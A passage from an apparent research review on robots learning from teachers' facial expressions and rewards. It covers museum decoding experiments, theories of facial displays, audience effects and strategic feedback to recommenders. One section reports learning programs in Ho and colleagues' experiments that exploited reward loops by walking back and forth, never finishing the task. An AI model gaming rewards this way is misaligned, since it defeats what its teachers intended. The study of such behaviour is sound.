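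n = 4 × (1 − (2a − 1)²) / (2a − 1)²

reactions to the same action. With the accuracies in the table, that is about 35 reactions with neither instruction nor competition, 21 with the instruction, 15 with competition and 9 with both. The calculation assumes that the decoder's errors are independent of each other, so it is too optimistic for a teacher who always smiles when she is annoyed.

However, Li and colleagues tested the accuracies only against random guessing. All four groups did much better than that, which shows that faces carried some information about the key presses, but not that instructed faces carried more than uninstructed ones. Their short 2021 summary doesn't add that comparison. The enormous number of key presses doesn't rule out a chance difference between groups, because some people are much easier to read than others and each group contained only 100 to 154 people. If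 accuracy varied between individuals with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a four-point gap between the two groups without a leaderboard would be nearly three standard errors, and unlikely to be chance. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the gap would be about one and a half standard errors, and chance could easily explain it.

Li and colleagues scored the decoder on whether it could recover the key press, and they had told instructed visitors to match their faces to their key presses, so part of any gain in accuracy reflects how well people followed the instruction. A visitor who followed it perfectly would have been easy to decode even if her face revealed nothing about her opinion beyond what the key press did. This isn't a serious problem for a designer who only wants the face to replace the key, but it is for anyone who hopes that the face will reveal more than the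 teacher chooses to report.

On this reading, the surprising thing is how little the instruction achieved. Suppose that instructed visitors made an unmistakable face with a share c of their key presses, and were otherwise as readable as the visitors who had neither the instruction nor the leaderboard. Then

0.66 × (1 − c) + 1 × c = 0.70,

which makes c about 12%. If the decoder read performed faces correctly only 85% of the time, c would be about 21%. Either most key presses came without a performed face, or the performed faces were hard to read.

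The pace of the task may explain this. The decoder's data contained more than 400 key presses per person, about one every two seconds over a full session and more often early on. A deliberate smile takes a second or two to appear and fade, so a visitor who alternated between approval and disapproval could hardly have made a separate face for each press. The two-second windows must often have overlapped, so that the data paired the same expression with two different answers. A slower robot or some practice would give a performer a fairer chance.

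Li and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to greater expressiveness, but the link is indirect. Before giving the video to the decoder, they warped every face so that the landmarks sat in the same places, which removed most of the movement they had measured in the landmark analysis. The decoder had to use what remained, such as shading, wrinkles and visible teeth. Bigger expressions probably change these too, but nobody checked whether the visitors whose faces moved most were also the easiest to decode.

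Competition raised accuracy more than the instruction did. It added seven points for visitors who weren't asked to do anything with their faces and eight for those who were, while the instruction added four points without a leaderboard and five with one. This suggests that designers who would rather not instruct teachers can get more readable faces by giving people a reason to care about the outcome, much as Cui and colleagues did with poker chips. The two approaches also seem compatible, since the group with both had the highest accuracy.

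Competition may also have helped by making the key presses more consistent, since the decoder's score depends on them as well as on the faces. Visitors who wanted to beat their relatives may have paid closer attention, which would have given the decoder cleaner answers to learn from even if their faces had not changed. The landmark results suggest that their faces did change, but the accuracy figures alone can't show how much of the improvement came from that.

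### Could the character have learned from faces?

Li and colleagues also simulated training the character from visitors' faces. They replayed each visitor's recorded session, replaced every key press with the decoder's guess, and let a new character learn from the guesses. They tested it in 20 games after every 200 time steps.

In the group with both the instruction and the leaderboard, the character scored about 10 points when it learned from decoded faces. It scored about 20 when it learned from the actual key presses, simplified to approval or disapproval, which is the feedback a perfect decoder would have given. In the other three groups, learning from decoded faces was only a little better than learning from random feedback. All of these scores are low, since finishing a level earns 100 points. Scores also fell partway through training, which Li and colleagues attribute to visitors teaching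 harder skills such as picking up mushrooms, for which the game gives no points.

The simulation gives some support for asking teachers to perform, because faces were of real use to the character only in a group that had been asked to do so. But that group was also competing, and neither the instruction nor the competition was enough on its own. The result may simply mean that faces become useful once a decoder reaches a certain accuracy, by whatever means.

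In the simulation, the decoder also analysed a face only when the visitor had pressed a key, so it didn't have to do the hardest part of the job, which is to identify which expressions are feedback. A robot without keys would have to pick out the performed smiles from everything else a face does in 15 minutes. The experiment therefore didn't test whether deliberate cues are better timed or easier to recognise as feedback, which are two of the main reasons for asking for them. The visitors never saw a character respond to their expressions, so they couldn't learn which ones worked.

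### Does performing make people worse teachers?

The researchers predicted that the instruction would make people think about their faces and give worse feedback with the keys, and that their characters would play worse as a result. The experiment was well suited to testing this because facial expressions had no influence on the character, so any difference in its play had to come from the key feedback.

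In their 2015 report, Li and colleagues found differences in the predicted direction, but they were small and could easily have been due to chance. Characters whose trainers had received the instruction finished with lower scores, both without a leaderboard (p = 0.21) and with one (p = 0.28). The effect sizes were 0.06 and 0.04 out of a maximum of 1. Instructed visitors pressed the feedback keys about as often as uninstructed ones, so if the instruction did any harm, it must have made their judgements less accurate or their timing worse.

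A second report, *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016), found that the instruction significantly worsened training by female visitors, especially those under 13 (p = 0.008) and those whose characters played badly (p = 0.01). The researchers had set out to see whether the extra mental load varied with age or gender. But dividing visitors by gender, age and how well their characters played creates many possible comparisons, and a few will look significant by chance.

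The results for competition depended on the choice of analysis. The 2015 report found no significant improvement in the characters' final play (p = 0.30 without the instruction and 0.21 with it), while the 2016 report, using a different test on the same experiment, found a significant one (p = 0.035). The finding about girls comes from the second analysis and should be tested in a new experiment before anyone relies on it.

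If performing does distract teachers, designers would have to weigh that against the gain in readable faces, and the balance would depend on the robot. The museum visitors had two jobs, pressing keys and making expressions, and only one of them benefited the characters. A teacher with no keys would have only her face to manage, and might find performing less distracting than the visitors did.

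## The case that expressions are always addressed to an audience

Alan Fridlund, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argues that people make faces to influence someone, even when nobody else is in the room. In his view, the warehouse worker who grimaced at a dropped box was already addressing somebody, perhaps herself or a colleague she imagined telling about it. Designers who leave teachers uninstructed and designers who ask them to perform both assume that people have a natural reaction, meant for nobody, which a performed one replaces. Fridlund rejects that assumption. If he is right, the worker produced no private signal that an engineer could spoil by telling her about the camera.

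### Two accounts of what moves the face

Crivelli and Fridlund (2018), in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, call this the behavioural ecology view. They treat human facial displays like the signals of other animals. A smile invites someone to play or be friendly, a pout asks for care, and a scowl presses someone to give way. Each display indicates what the person may do next and serves to change what the other person does, without requiring any particular feeling. *The Behavioral Ecology View of Facial Displays, 25 Years Later* (Fridlund, 2015) gives the example of a person who accuses a partner of infidelity with an upturned nose and a suitable tone of voice. The display serves the same function whether the accuser is disgusted, devastated, or relieved and staging the row to hide an affair of their own.

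Fridlund also speaks of a displayer's "intent", but he infers it from where the interaction is heading and doesn't assume people know or could describe what they intend. A grimace can therefore be unplanned and still be addressed to someone.

The main rival account comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman. In *Facial Expressions* (1999), he argues that particular emotions are connected to particular facial configurations in every culture, probably through natural selection, though people can also hold back an expression or fake one. Much of this control follows display rules, which people learn early in life for managing their expressions (Matsumoto, Hwang and Ekman, 2017, *Subjective Experience and the Expression of Emotion in Humans*). For example, someone who feels disgusted in front of a senior colleague may smile because she has learned not to show disgust to her seniors. Ekman and his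 allies expect such control to be imperfect, so traces of disgust may still show on her face.

Neither side wrote its theory about people who teach robots, but each theory implies something about what happens when a teacher learns that a robot is watching her. On Ekman's account, her evaluation still produces a feeling, and the feeling still tends to move her face. Knowing about the robot matters only if it triggers a display rule, which depends on who she thinks will see her. A designer should then prefer the reactions she had before she knew, and might recover something from the later ones by looking for leaks, where the feeling shows despite her attempt to control it.

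On the behavioural ecology view, the teacher's reactions before she knew they trained the robot were addressed to someone else, and were no purer than her later ones. Once she knows, she has a new audience, and her expressions will change according to what she wants from it. If she thinks a frown will make the arm grip better, she has a new reason to frown. This prediction is not reassuring for designers, because if expressions are tools for influencing others, telling someone that a machine will respond to her frown may change her behaviour more than it would if expressions mostly revealed feelings.

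A decoder could still work under either theory. Crivelli and Fridlund describe a project in which people taught a robot the names of objects while a camera filmed their faces. The researchers labeled each clip by whether the robot had named the object correctly. They made no assumption about what the teacher felt, so it didn't matter whether the teacher was expressing disappointment or prompting the robot. With a face model fitted to each teacher, the software could tell successes from failures about as well as the average human observer.

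### Bowlers who waited to smile

In *Social and emotional messages of smiling* (1979), Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston tested whether people smile because something good has happened or to influence others. They observed bowlers, who watch the ball hit the pins with their backs to their friends and then turn round, so they see the result before they face their friends. Over 1,793 balls, bowlers often smiled when looking at or talking to other people, but not necessarily after a strike or a spare. In a second study of 166 balls, they rarely smiled while facing the pins but often did when facing their friends. *The Psychology of Smiling*, a popular account by All About Psychology, reports that after a strike or spare, 4% of bowlers smiled while still facing the pins and 42% smiled after turning round.

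Timing may explain some of that difference, because a bowler who has turned round has also had a few more seconds to enjoy her strike. Kraut and Johnston's other observations suggest that emotion may play a larger part. At a hockey game (3,726 faces), fans smiled when they were talking to each other, but they also smiled after events that favoured their team. In a sample of 663 pedestrians, people smiled much more when they were in conversation and slightly more in good weather. Kraut and Johnston concluded that smiling is strongly linked to social motives and erratically linked to emotion, which is a weaker claim than Fridlund's.

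A later study of judo fighters, which Crivelli and Fridlund cite, fits the same pattern. Only about 20% of the fighters who won medal matches smiled as the match ended, and those who did tended to be engaging with the audience.

A teacher watching a robot arm is like a bowler facing the pins. If she behaves as the bowlers did, she will smile mostly at the colleague she turns to afterwards, and a camera on the arm will record few of her smiles. It would record more if she came to regard the arm itself as an audience.

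### A friend in another room

The bowlers had real friends behind them. To claim that solitary expressions are social too, Fridlund had to show that an absent audience can change them. He tried to show this in *Sociality of Solitary Smiling* (Fridlund, 1991). Sixty-four students watched a 13-minute videotape of babies, a dog, sea otters and a comedy sketch while electrodes on their cheeks measured activity in the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth.

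Sixteen of the students came and watched alone. The other 48 each brought a friend. Sixteen of them watched with the friend beside them. Another 16 watched alone but believed the friend was watching the same tape down the hall, and the last 16 believed the friend was down the hall taking psychological tests. In fact, those friends had gone to the control room.

To keep the students from thinking about their faces, Fridlund told them that the electrodes on the head and face picked up brain waves and that it didn't matter how they behaved. When he asked them afterwards to guess the purpose of the experiment, only five mentioned smiling, laughing or movement. The table gives the average muscle activity in microvolts, converted from the logarithms Fridlund reports, and the students' ratings of how happy they felt.

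| Viewing condition | Left cheek | Right cheek | Happiness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no friend | 14.8 | 20.2 | 58.1 |
| Alone, friend believed to be taking tests | 18.2 | 19.7 | 60.8 |
| Alone, friend believed to be watching too | 26.6 | 26.1 | 53.6 |
| Friend in the room | 27.4 | 26.8 | 65.4 |

Students who believed that a friend was watching the same tape elsewhere smiled about as much as those with a friend beside them, and more than those who had come alone (p < 0.01). They did not report feeling happier; their average rating was the lowest of the four groups, although the differences in happiness could easily have been due to chance. Students whose friends were supposedly taking tests fell in between in how much they smiled, but Fridlund is cautious about this group because its results did not differ reliably from the others. His test statistics imply that muscle activity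 shared about 16% of its variance with the viewing condition and about 5% with reported happiness.

People don't seem to expect this result. Fridlund described the experiment to 24 undergraduates and to five graduate students studying faces and emotion. Both groups predicted that smiling would rise and fall with happiness, and that an imagined companion would have much less effect than a real one. A robot designer with the same intuitions would assume that social influence doesn't affect a teacher sitting alone.

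Fridlund's experiment is better evidence that company affects smiling than that feeling has no effect. He varied the company but showed everyone the same film, so he could detect an effect of feeling only through differences in how much individual students enjoyed it. With 16 people in a condition, a simple correlation weaker than about 0.5 would not be statistically significant. Fridlund accepts that his results don't rule out a role for emotion. In *The Intensity of Facial Expression Is Determined by Underlying Affective State and Social Situation* (1995), Hess, Banse and Kappas varied both the company and how funny the films were, and found that smiling depended on the film and the company together. Fridlund counts their study as a replication of his own, which it is, but it also supports part of Ekman's account.

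Fridlund tested whether the happier students smiled more than the less happy ones, but robot designers also need to know whether one person's smiles follow changes in that person's feelings. A decoder fitted to one teacher has to distinguish her good moments from her bad ones, and she may smile at the right times even if she smiles less than everyone else. Ekman cites two studies that looked for this link within individuals. One compared each person's expressions with that same person's reports, and the other helped people recall what they had felt at specific moments. Both found a strong link between face and feeling. Fridlund could not have detected such a link from one happiness rating for a 13-minute tape.

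Ekman and a colleague also dismissed experiments like Fridlund's for not distinguishing smiles of enjoyment from other smiles. Fridlund replied that these smiles came from people sitting alone, and that Ekman had always regarded solitary expressions as the genuine ones.

Critics can also object that the theory is impossible to refute, because its defenders can suggest an audience for any smile. Even the students who came alone smiled more during the tape than before it. Fridlund suggests that they may have been thinking of an absent friend, or that the experimenter and the measuring equipment served as an audience. He answers the objection by saying that researchers can still vary how social a situation is and test whether expressions change with it, as he did. That supports the claim that audiences change expressions, which is the part that matters for robots, but it doesn't establish that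 every expression has an audience. Teachers may still have private reactions that could be lost when they know a robot is learning from them.

### Smiling at the man in the white coat

Fridlund's audiences made people more expressive, but an audience can also make them hide what they feel. In the best-known example, an experiment by Ekman and Wallace Friesen, students in Tokyo and California watched a neutral travel film and then unpleasant films of surgery and accidents. Ekman says they did not know a hidden camera was filming them, so this is one of the few experiments with a condition in which people believed nobody was recording their faces.

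When the students were alone, the Japanese and the Americans made almost the same facial movements at the same points in the film. Later a scientist in a white coat sat with each student during another unpleasant film. The Japanese students now showed fewer negative expressions and more positive ones than the Americans. Ekman argues that both groups felt the same revulsion, but that the Japanese students covered it with a smile because of a Japanese display rule against showing it to an authority figure.

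Ekman reports and answers several of Fridlund's objections. One is that a fifth of the students showed no facial activity. Ekman replies that some people are inexpressive and that the proportion was the same in both countries. Fridlund also objected that the two groups behaved alike when the man in the white coat interviewed them between films, when they should have differed if his authority was what mattered. Ekman replies that the interview provoked no strong negative feeling, so the students had nothing to mask. That is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it.

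The objection about feelings is harder to answer. The researchers asked the students what they felt but never analysed the replies, because Ekman thought the rule against showing disgust to the scientist would also stop Japanese students from reporting it to him. He relied instead on earlier research in which similar films produced the same bodily responses in Japanese and American viewers. But those results can't show what the students felt with the scientist in the room, so the experiment doesn't establish that the Japanese students were suppressing anything.

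In 1997 Ekman weakened the comparison further by conceding that some people may follow display rules even when alone, or may imagine how others would react and behave accordingly. Fridlund asks how anyone could then know that the solitary students in Tokyo and California were showing unmanaged expressions. Ekman's account now has much the same weakness as Fridlund's, because a theorist can invoke a solitary display rule as freely as an imagined audience.

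Both accounts can explain what the Japanese students did. Ekman would say they concealed disgust, and Fridlund would say they were being polite to a man of higher status. Under either account, if a robot arm drops a box and its teacher smiles because her supervisor is standing beside her, software that counts smiles as approval will teach the arm to drop boxes.

A separate experiment shows that people can hide an expression without losing the feeling behind it. In *Emotional Suppression* (1993), Gross and Levenson showed people a disgusting film and asked some of them to behave so that anyone watching would not know they felt anything. Those people showed less on their faces but reported as much disgust as the others. Their heart rates fell, and they moved less and blinked more, while other measures, such as skin conductance, indicated that their nervous systems were more aroused. A teacher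 who keeps a straight face may therefore still have an opinion of the robot, though a camera that tracks her mouth and brows would have trouble detecting it. The participants were following an instruction, however, and someone who restrains herself out of politeness may do it less thoroughly.

### Friends and strangers

Company doesn't always affect facial expressions in the same way, and its effect can depend on who is present. In another experiment that Crivelli and Fridlund describe, people left a laboratory expecting the plain corridor they had come in by and found a bright green furnished room. Those with a friend showed more surprise on their faces than those with a stranger or alone, yet the groups did not differ in how surprised they said they were.

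Parkinson (2005) reviews the dispute in *Do facial movements express emotions or communicate motives?* and concludes that other people can reduce or increase facial responses, depending on the kind and strength of the emotion and the people's relationship. He finds that display rules and social motives both explain why people sometimes show less in company. Some of the increases are harder to explain if faces mainly express emotion.

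This may help explain why the museum's leaderboard made visitors more expressive, since it gave them a familiar audience to think about as well as something to compete for. A leaderboard may not have the same effect on warehouse workers who barely know each other.

### Does a robot count as an audience?

The audiences in all of these experiments were human. A worker might treat a robot arm with a camera as a new kind of audience, or as just a tool.

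Some evidence suggests that people treat machines socially. When Reeves and Nass (1996) asked people to rate a computer's performance, they gave more favourable ratings if that computer asked the questions than if a different one did. People who are polite to a computer about its own work might well be polite to a robot they are teaching, and smile encouragingly when it has done badly. But the politeness in this study was in people's answers to questions, and it may not extend to their facial expressions.

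In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) gave forty students a mock job interview over a loudspeaker while a hidden camera filmed them. All the students heard the same ten recorded questions in the same distorted male voice, but half believed the interviewer was a person and half believed it was an artificially intelligent program. The students smiled during 13.2% of the questions from the "human" and 8.4% of those from the "computer" (p < 0.05). They also tried to fill silences on 47% of the "human" questions and 28% of the "computer" ones. The two groups did not differ in how happy they said they were or in their opinion of the interviewer.

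The computer received about two-thirds as many smiles as the human. Only about a third of the students in the human group believed they had been talking to a person, so the gap might have been larger if the deception had worked better. But no group answered the questions without an interviewer, so it isn't clear whether the smiles in the computer group were meant for the computer. The results for frowns were too unevenly distributed to analyse, which is unfortunate because a robot learns what to avoid from frowns.

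The students also had no reason to think that the interviewer could see them. They wore a microphone and did not know about the camera, so they were smiling as people smile on the telephone. A teacher who knows that the robot can see her face and will act on her expressions might well direct more of them at it than the students did at the computer.

Other research suggests that machines are a weaker audience than people. Schechtman and Horowitz (2003) found that people behaved differently in conversation when they believed their partner was a person rather than a program. *Robot Social Presence and Gender* cites earlier findings that people are more truthful with computers. If this extends to facial expressions, a teacher alone with a robot would have less reason to flatter it or hide her irritation.

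Crivelli and Fridlund leave open whether people make different faces at machines. They think inanimate objects can serve as an audience, and point out that people make faces at computers that crash and at drinks machines that keep their change. But they expect these faces to be brief and to vary little, because a drinks machine doesn't react, whereas another person's responses keep prompting adjustments. This might explain some of the blank faces in Ghent, as Janssens and colleagues wondered, since their scripted robot never responded to its listeners' expressions.

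### Who is behind the camera

A camera can suggest a human audience even when only software uses the pictures. Fridlund doubts that anyone left alone in a psychology laboratory feels certain that no one is watching. An employee who imagines an audience at work is likely to include her manager in it.

Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 workers in the United States about software that infers employees' emotions. The workers saw it as a deep violation of their privacy. The interviews suggested that people might manage their expressions under such software, both to show the mood their employer expects and to hide their real feelings. However, the sample was small, and the study recorded what people said they would do, not their facial expressions. People may also overestimate how long they could keep up a pleasant expression during an eight-hour shift.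 Still, their answers agree with the behaviour of the Japanese students, who had much less at stake than a job.

Telling the warehouse worker that her reactions only train the robot might not help much. She would have to believe that nobody else will see the recordings or judge her by how often she looked annoyed.

### Which way each audience pushes

The evidence is strongest for friends who share the experience, since their presence tends to make people smile more. A robot would probably get livelier reactions from two friends teaching it together than from either of them alone. Those reactions would not necessarily be more accurate, since the students in Fridlund's study smiled more without reporting more happiness. A designer who wants readable faces could have friends teach the robot together, but should then fit the decoder to recordings made with friends present. Strangers appear to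 elicit less expression than friends do, though the effect may vary with the emotion.

An authority figure, or a camera that an employee associates with one, is likely to make people hide negative reactions and sometimes replace them with smiles. This is the most harmful change for a robot because the hidden frowns would have revealed its mistakes. The size of the effect is uncertain because the evidence comes from one experiment, whose interpretation is disputed, and from interviews with workers. The experiment also found that the effect varied between cultures.

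A robot that watches and does nothing is probably a weak audience. Telling teachers that it is watching may make little difference if they are sure that no person will see the pictures. If the robot visibly responds to their faces, the behavioural ecology view predicts more frequent and more varied expressions, because a frown now has an effect. Ekman's account would allow the same result, since people can fabricate expressions when they have a reason to. The theories differ about a teacher who expects nothing from the robot and imagines nobody else watching. Ekman would still expect a bad grip to show on her face, while Fridlund would expect any frown to be addressed to someone.

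## Do teachers report their evaluation or try to steer the learner?

A teacher who knows that her reactions train the robot can choose them for their effect rather than to report her evaluation. Suppose a warehouse robot arm has just dropped its fifth box in a row, though with a slightly better grip than before. The teacher still thinks the grip was bad, and a frown would report that. But she might smile to steer the arm, because she worries that more disapproval will make it abandon this kind of grip just as it is improving.

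A teacher may deliberately perform an expression either to report her evaluation or to steer the robot, so knowing that she is performing doesn't show which she is doing. If she is steering, her expression depends partly on what she thinks the robot will do in response, so it could change if an engineer told her that the robot learns in a different way. If she is only reporting her evaluation, that information wouldn't change her expression.

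Several experiments show that people adapt deliberate feedback to the learner, but none of them studied facial expressions. All but one deal only with explicit feedback, such as rewards that people give by pressing a button or moving a slider. The exception, an experiment on music recommendation, also measured how long people listened to each song. The experiments therefore show what teachers try to tell a learner when they have an easy way to do it, but not whether they do the same with their faces.

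### Rewards that look ahead

Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied people training a simulated robot in a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen. The players used rewards to evaluate what the robot had done, but also to guide what it would do next. Learning software usually treats a reward only as feedback on past actions. For example, a warehouse worker might praise a robot arm while it hovers over the right box, meaning "pick that one up". Software that credited her praise to the last movement would teach the arm to hover. When Thomaz and Breazeal changed the simulated robot so that people could guide it, it learned significantly better on several measures.

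They later gave teachers a separate button for motivating the robot, and the teachers then used the reward signal less for encouragement. Some of the earlier rewards had evidently been encouragement, like the smile at the fifth dropped box. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, also report that people adjusted their teaching as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. Someone who was only reporting their evaluation would have no reason to do that.

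### Treats as messages

A reward can act as an incentive, which the learner will work to get more of, or as a message that the learner is doing the right thing. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested which of these people intend when they teach.

Their participants taught a virtual dog to cross a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog started at the bottom left and had to follow a path two tiles up and two tiles right to a house, staying off the four garden tiles. Participants responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats.

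Suppose a teacher guides a dog home by giving it 1 point for every correct step and taking away 1 for every wrong one. A dog that goes up, up and right earns 3 points. If it then walks down two tiles through the garden, it loses 2, and stepping left out of the garden earns it 1 more and brings it back to the start with a net gain of 2 points. A dog that only wanted points would keep repeating this loop and never enter the house, whereas a dog that understood the points as messages would learn which steps were correct and go home.

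In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 separate steps, and 36 of them gave feedback that created at least one loop of steps that earned a net positive reward. In a later experiment, the dog followed a script in which it gradually improved. Even after it had completed the task perfectly seven days in a row, people still rewarded the steps along the path, although less than before.

Ho and colleagues then had people teach real learning programs, with 180 participants in each of three experiments. Programs that treated feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted learned the whole task. Programs built to maximise their rewards learned to stay on the path but mostly failed to finish, because they could earn more by walking back and forth. Simulated teachers who gave a large reward only for reaching the house could train every program. But the human teachers did not cut the rewards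 that these programs were exploiting, and in one experiment they gave the largest rewards to the programs that exploited them best. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child.

People therefore seem to use rewards as messages, but those messages may simply report what they think of each step. Fifteen of the 39 people in the first experiment roughly followed this pattern, rewarding correct steps and punishing wrong ones. Sixteen others tended to reward any step that kept the dog on the path, even if it was walking away from the house. Most of the 16 had mentioned the house when asked to describe the goal, so they had probably understood the task. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the rest. If so, they were using rewards to steer the dog's learning, even when they knew a step was wrong. Or they may just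 have been judging whether the dog was allowed to be where it was.

The teachers' failure to adapt should concern designers. A teacher who steers relies on her idea of how the learner works, and these teachers kept assuming that the learner understood them even while its behavior showed otherwise.

### The same step, praised or punished

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether feedback on an action depends on the learner's policy, which is its current rule for choosing actions. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing any green ones. They knew from the start that the dog might be bad, alright or good at this. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour round them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

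Each participant saw the dog behave in one of these ways for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants' feedback on the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 to 50, averaged 9.8 if the dog had previously been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good. The difference between the bad dog and the other two was statistically significant, though feedback varied a lot between individuals. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

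A decoder fitted to teachers of bad dogs would learn to associate approval with the detour, and it would be wrong about teachers of good dogs. A teacher who praises a bad dog for taking a detour may honestly think the step is an improvement, as Knox and Stone's remark about rising expectations would suggest, or she may think it poor and praise it as a tactic. The feedback would look the same in both cases, and only her private rating of the step could show which it was.

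Ho and colleagues' experiment with the improving dog comes closer to providing one, because participants also rated the dog's ability at the end of each day. While the dog was improving, these ratings tracked its true ability, with an average correlation of 0.93. Yet people rewarded the same correct steps less and less over the following week, when the dog was performing perfectly. They had presumably noticed that it knew the task and felt it needed less praise, but boredom could have had the same effect. The ratings also covered a whole day, so they don't show what anyone thought of a particular step.

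### Listeners who knew what the software counted

The clearest evidence that people change their behaviour to suit a machine comes from Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They distinguish a naive user from a strategic one. A naive user responds to each song z with whatever behaviour b gives her the most enjoyment now, U(z, b). A strategic user tries to maximise the total over all the songs she will hear,

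U(z₁, b₁) + U(z₂, b₂) + … + U(z_T, b_T),

so she may skip a song she is enjoying if she thinks that will bring her better ones. Her behaviour depends on what she believes the software does with it and on whether she will be there to benefit. A naive user's behaviour depends on neither.

Cen and colleagues therefore varied both. They analysed data from 657 people who used a music player for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random, so people's actions did not affect what they heard. Half believed the software would learn from their behaviour to recommend music to them at the end. The other half believed it was learning what people in general like. Before the second session, some participants also read that the software would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened.

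People who thought likes and dislikes mattered most used those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for people who thought listening time mattered most. Although nobody had told the second group anything about likes, they pressed the buttons 3.0 fewer times on average than people who had received no information about what counted, presumably because they now thought it was a waste of effort.

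The promise of personal recommendations had a separate effect. People who expected them pressed like or dislike 3.6 more times, skipped 3.0 more songs in the first five seconds and listened to each song for less time. Everyone in the experiment knew that software was learning from their behaviour, but only half had something to gain from what it learned. No experiment on teachers' faces has so clearly separated the effect of knowing that a machine is learning from the effect of having something to gain.

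Listening time is the closest measure here to a spontaneous cue, because people normally listen for as long as they want to, not to inform anyone. When people learned that the software was timing them, their listening times may have become more varied, as if they were playing favourites for longer and skipping the rest sooner, but the effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Expecting recommendations changed listening time more clearly. Those people had no reason to like the random songs less, so a shorter listen had become a less reliable sign of dislike. Behaviour that normally has another purpose can thus become partly strategic, though facial expressions may be harder to control than the decision to skip a song.

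Most of these changes do not show that anyone misled the software, since a person who presses "like" more often may like every one of those songs. The evidence of misleading feedback comes from a later survey, in which one participant reported hating a Blink-182 song but giving it a thumbs-up to get more punk music. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that they would not hear too many similar ones. About 47% of participants described behaving strategically on the platforms they use, but ChatGPT classified the answers, and its estimates varied widely over ten attempts (standard deviation 19 percentage points). Listeners also benefit personally from better recommendations, whereas a warehouse worker might not care enough about a robot's grip to plan her expressions.

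### What encouragement costs

How much a teacher's encouragement hides from the robot is easiest to see with invented figures. Suppose good and bad actions are equally common, and the teacher smiles or frowns after each one. The robot wants to know what she thought of the action. Before it sees her face it faces an even choice, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. For any other probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

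H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

If the face is right with probability p after good and bad actions alike, it carries 1 − H(p) bits. Take a spontaneous cue that is right 66% of the time, which is about how often the decoder matched the key presses of museum visitors who had neither the instruction nor the leaderboard. It carries

1 − H(0.66) = 1 − 0.925 = 0.075 bits.

A clear performed cue that is right 90% of the time carries

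1 − H(0.90) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits,

or about seven times as much.

Now suppose the performer treats half of the bad actions as good, to encourage the robot. She still produces a smile after 90% of good actions. After bad actions, the robot sees a smile 10% of the time when she is being honest and 90% of the time when she is being encouraging, which averages 50%. It therefore sees a smile after 70% of all actions. The information is the uncertainty about which expression will appear, minus the uncertainty that remains when the teacher's evaluation is known:

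H(0.70) − ½ × [H(0.90) + H(0.50)] = 0.881 − ½ × (0.469 + 1) = 0.147 bits.

If a teacher encourages the robot after half of its bad actions, the feedback loses nearly three-quarters of its information. The table shows the loss at other rates of encouragement.

| Bad actions treated as good | Information (bits) | Chance that a smile follows a good action | Chance that a frown follows a bad action |
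|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90% | 90% |
| A quarter | 0.30 | 75% | 88% |
| Half | 0.15 | 64% | 83% |
| Two-thirds | 0.075 | 59% | 79% |
| All | 0 | 50% | 50% |

At a rate of about two-thirds, the clear performed cue is no more informative than the faint spontaneous one, mostly because smiles become less reliable. Frowns remain fairly reliable, since a teacher who is trying to encourage the robot rarely frowns at a good action. A designer who suspects that teachers are encouraging the robot should therefore give more weight to frowns, but expect few of them.

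The calculation gives a favorable estimate of what the robot learns from the performer's cues, because it assumes that the decoder accounts for how often she smiles to encourage the robot. A decoder fitted to honest performances would still treat every smile as 90% reliable. But the figures measure only what the robot learns about her evaluation. Her smile may help the robot more than an honest frown would if it stops the arm from abandoning a promising grip.

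### When the face only copies the key

A teacher who has a key to press may also be asked to make a matching face, as the instructed visitors at the museum were. Whether the face is then worth recording depends on what it adds once the robot knows which key she pressed. The total can be split into two parts:

information from key and face together = information from the key + information the face adds once the key is known.

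If a teacher looks at the key she has chosen and makes the matching face, her expression gives the robot no information beyond the key. This is true even if the decoder identifies every expression correctly, because the robot could have predicted the expression from the key.

A much fainter reaction can be worth more. Suppose a teacher presses "approve" after every good action and, to be encouraging, after half of the bad ones. Approving presses then make up 75% of the total, and two-thirds of them follow good actions. A performed face that copies the key adds nothing to this. But suppose that her uninstructed face still reacts to what she really thinks and is right 66% of the time. After an approving press, the robot would see a positive reaction with probability

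⅔ × 0.66 + ⅓ × 0.34 = 0.553,

and the face would add H(0.553) − H(0.66), or about 0.067 bits. After a disapproving press it adds nothing, because in this example only bad actions receive one. The average is 0.75 × 0.067, or about 0.05 bits per action. That is very little, but a perfectly decoded copy would provide none at all. The example assumes that her real opinion still shows on her face while her finger is being encouraging, and that would have to be tested.

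Li and colleagues could not have found this kind of information because their decoder's only target was the key press. If a visitor pressed "approve" while her face showed doubt, detecting the doubt would have counted as an error. A suitable test would also need a private rating. The researcher would then check whether the key press and the face together predicted that rating better than the key press alone. None of the face experiments described so far did this.

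A teacher's facial expression could add information to a key press that has only two settings. It might show how strongly she feels or whether she hesitated, and it might appear before she presses the key. It can also convey something other than her evaluation. A teacher who presses "disapprove" and smiles may mean that the grip was bad but the arm should keep trying. The smile adds nothing about her opinion of the grip, but it could still help the arm if the software were able to use it. Even an expression that only duplicates the key press can replace it when the teacher's hands are full.

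### Learners that allow for the teacher's plan

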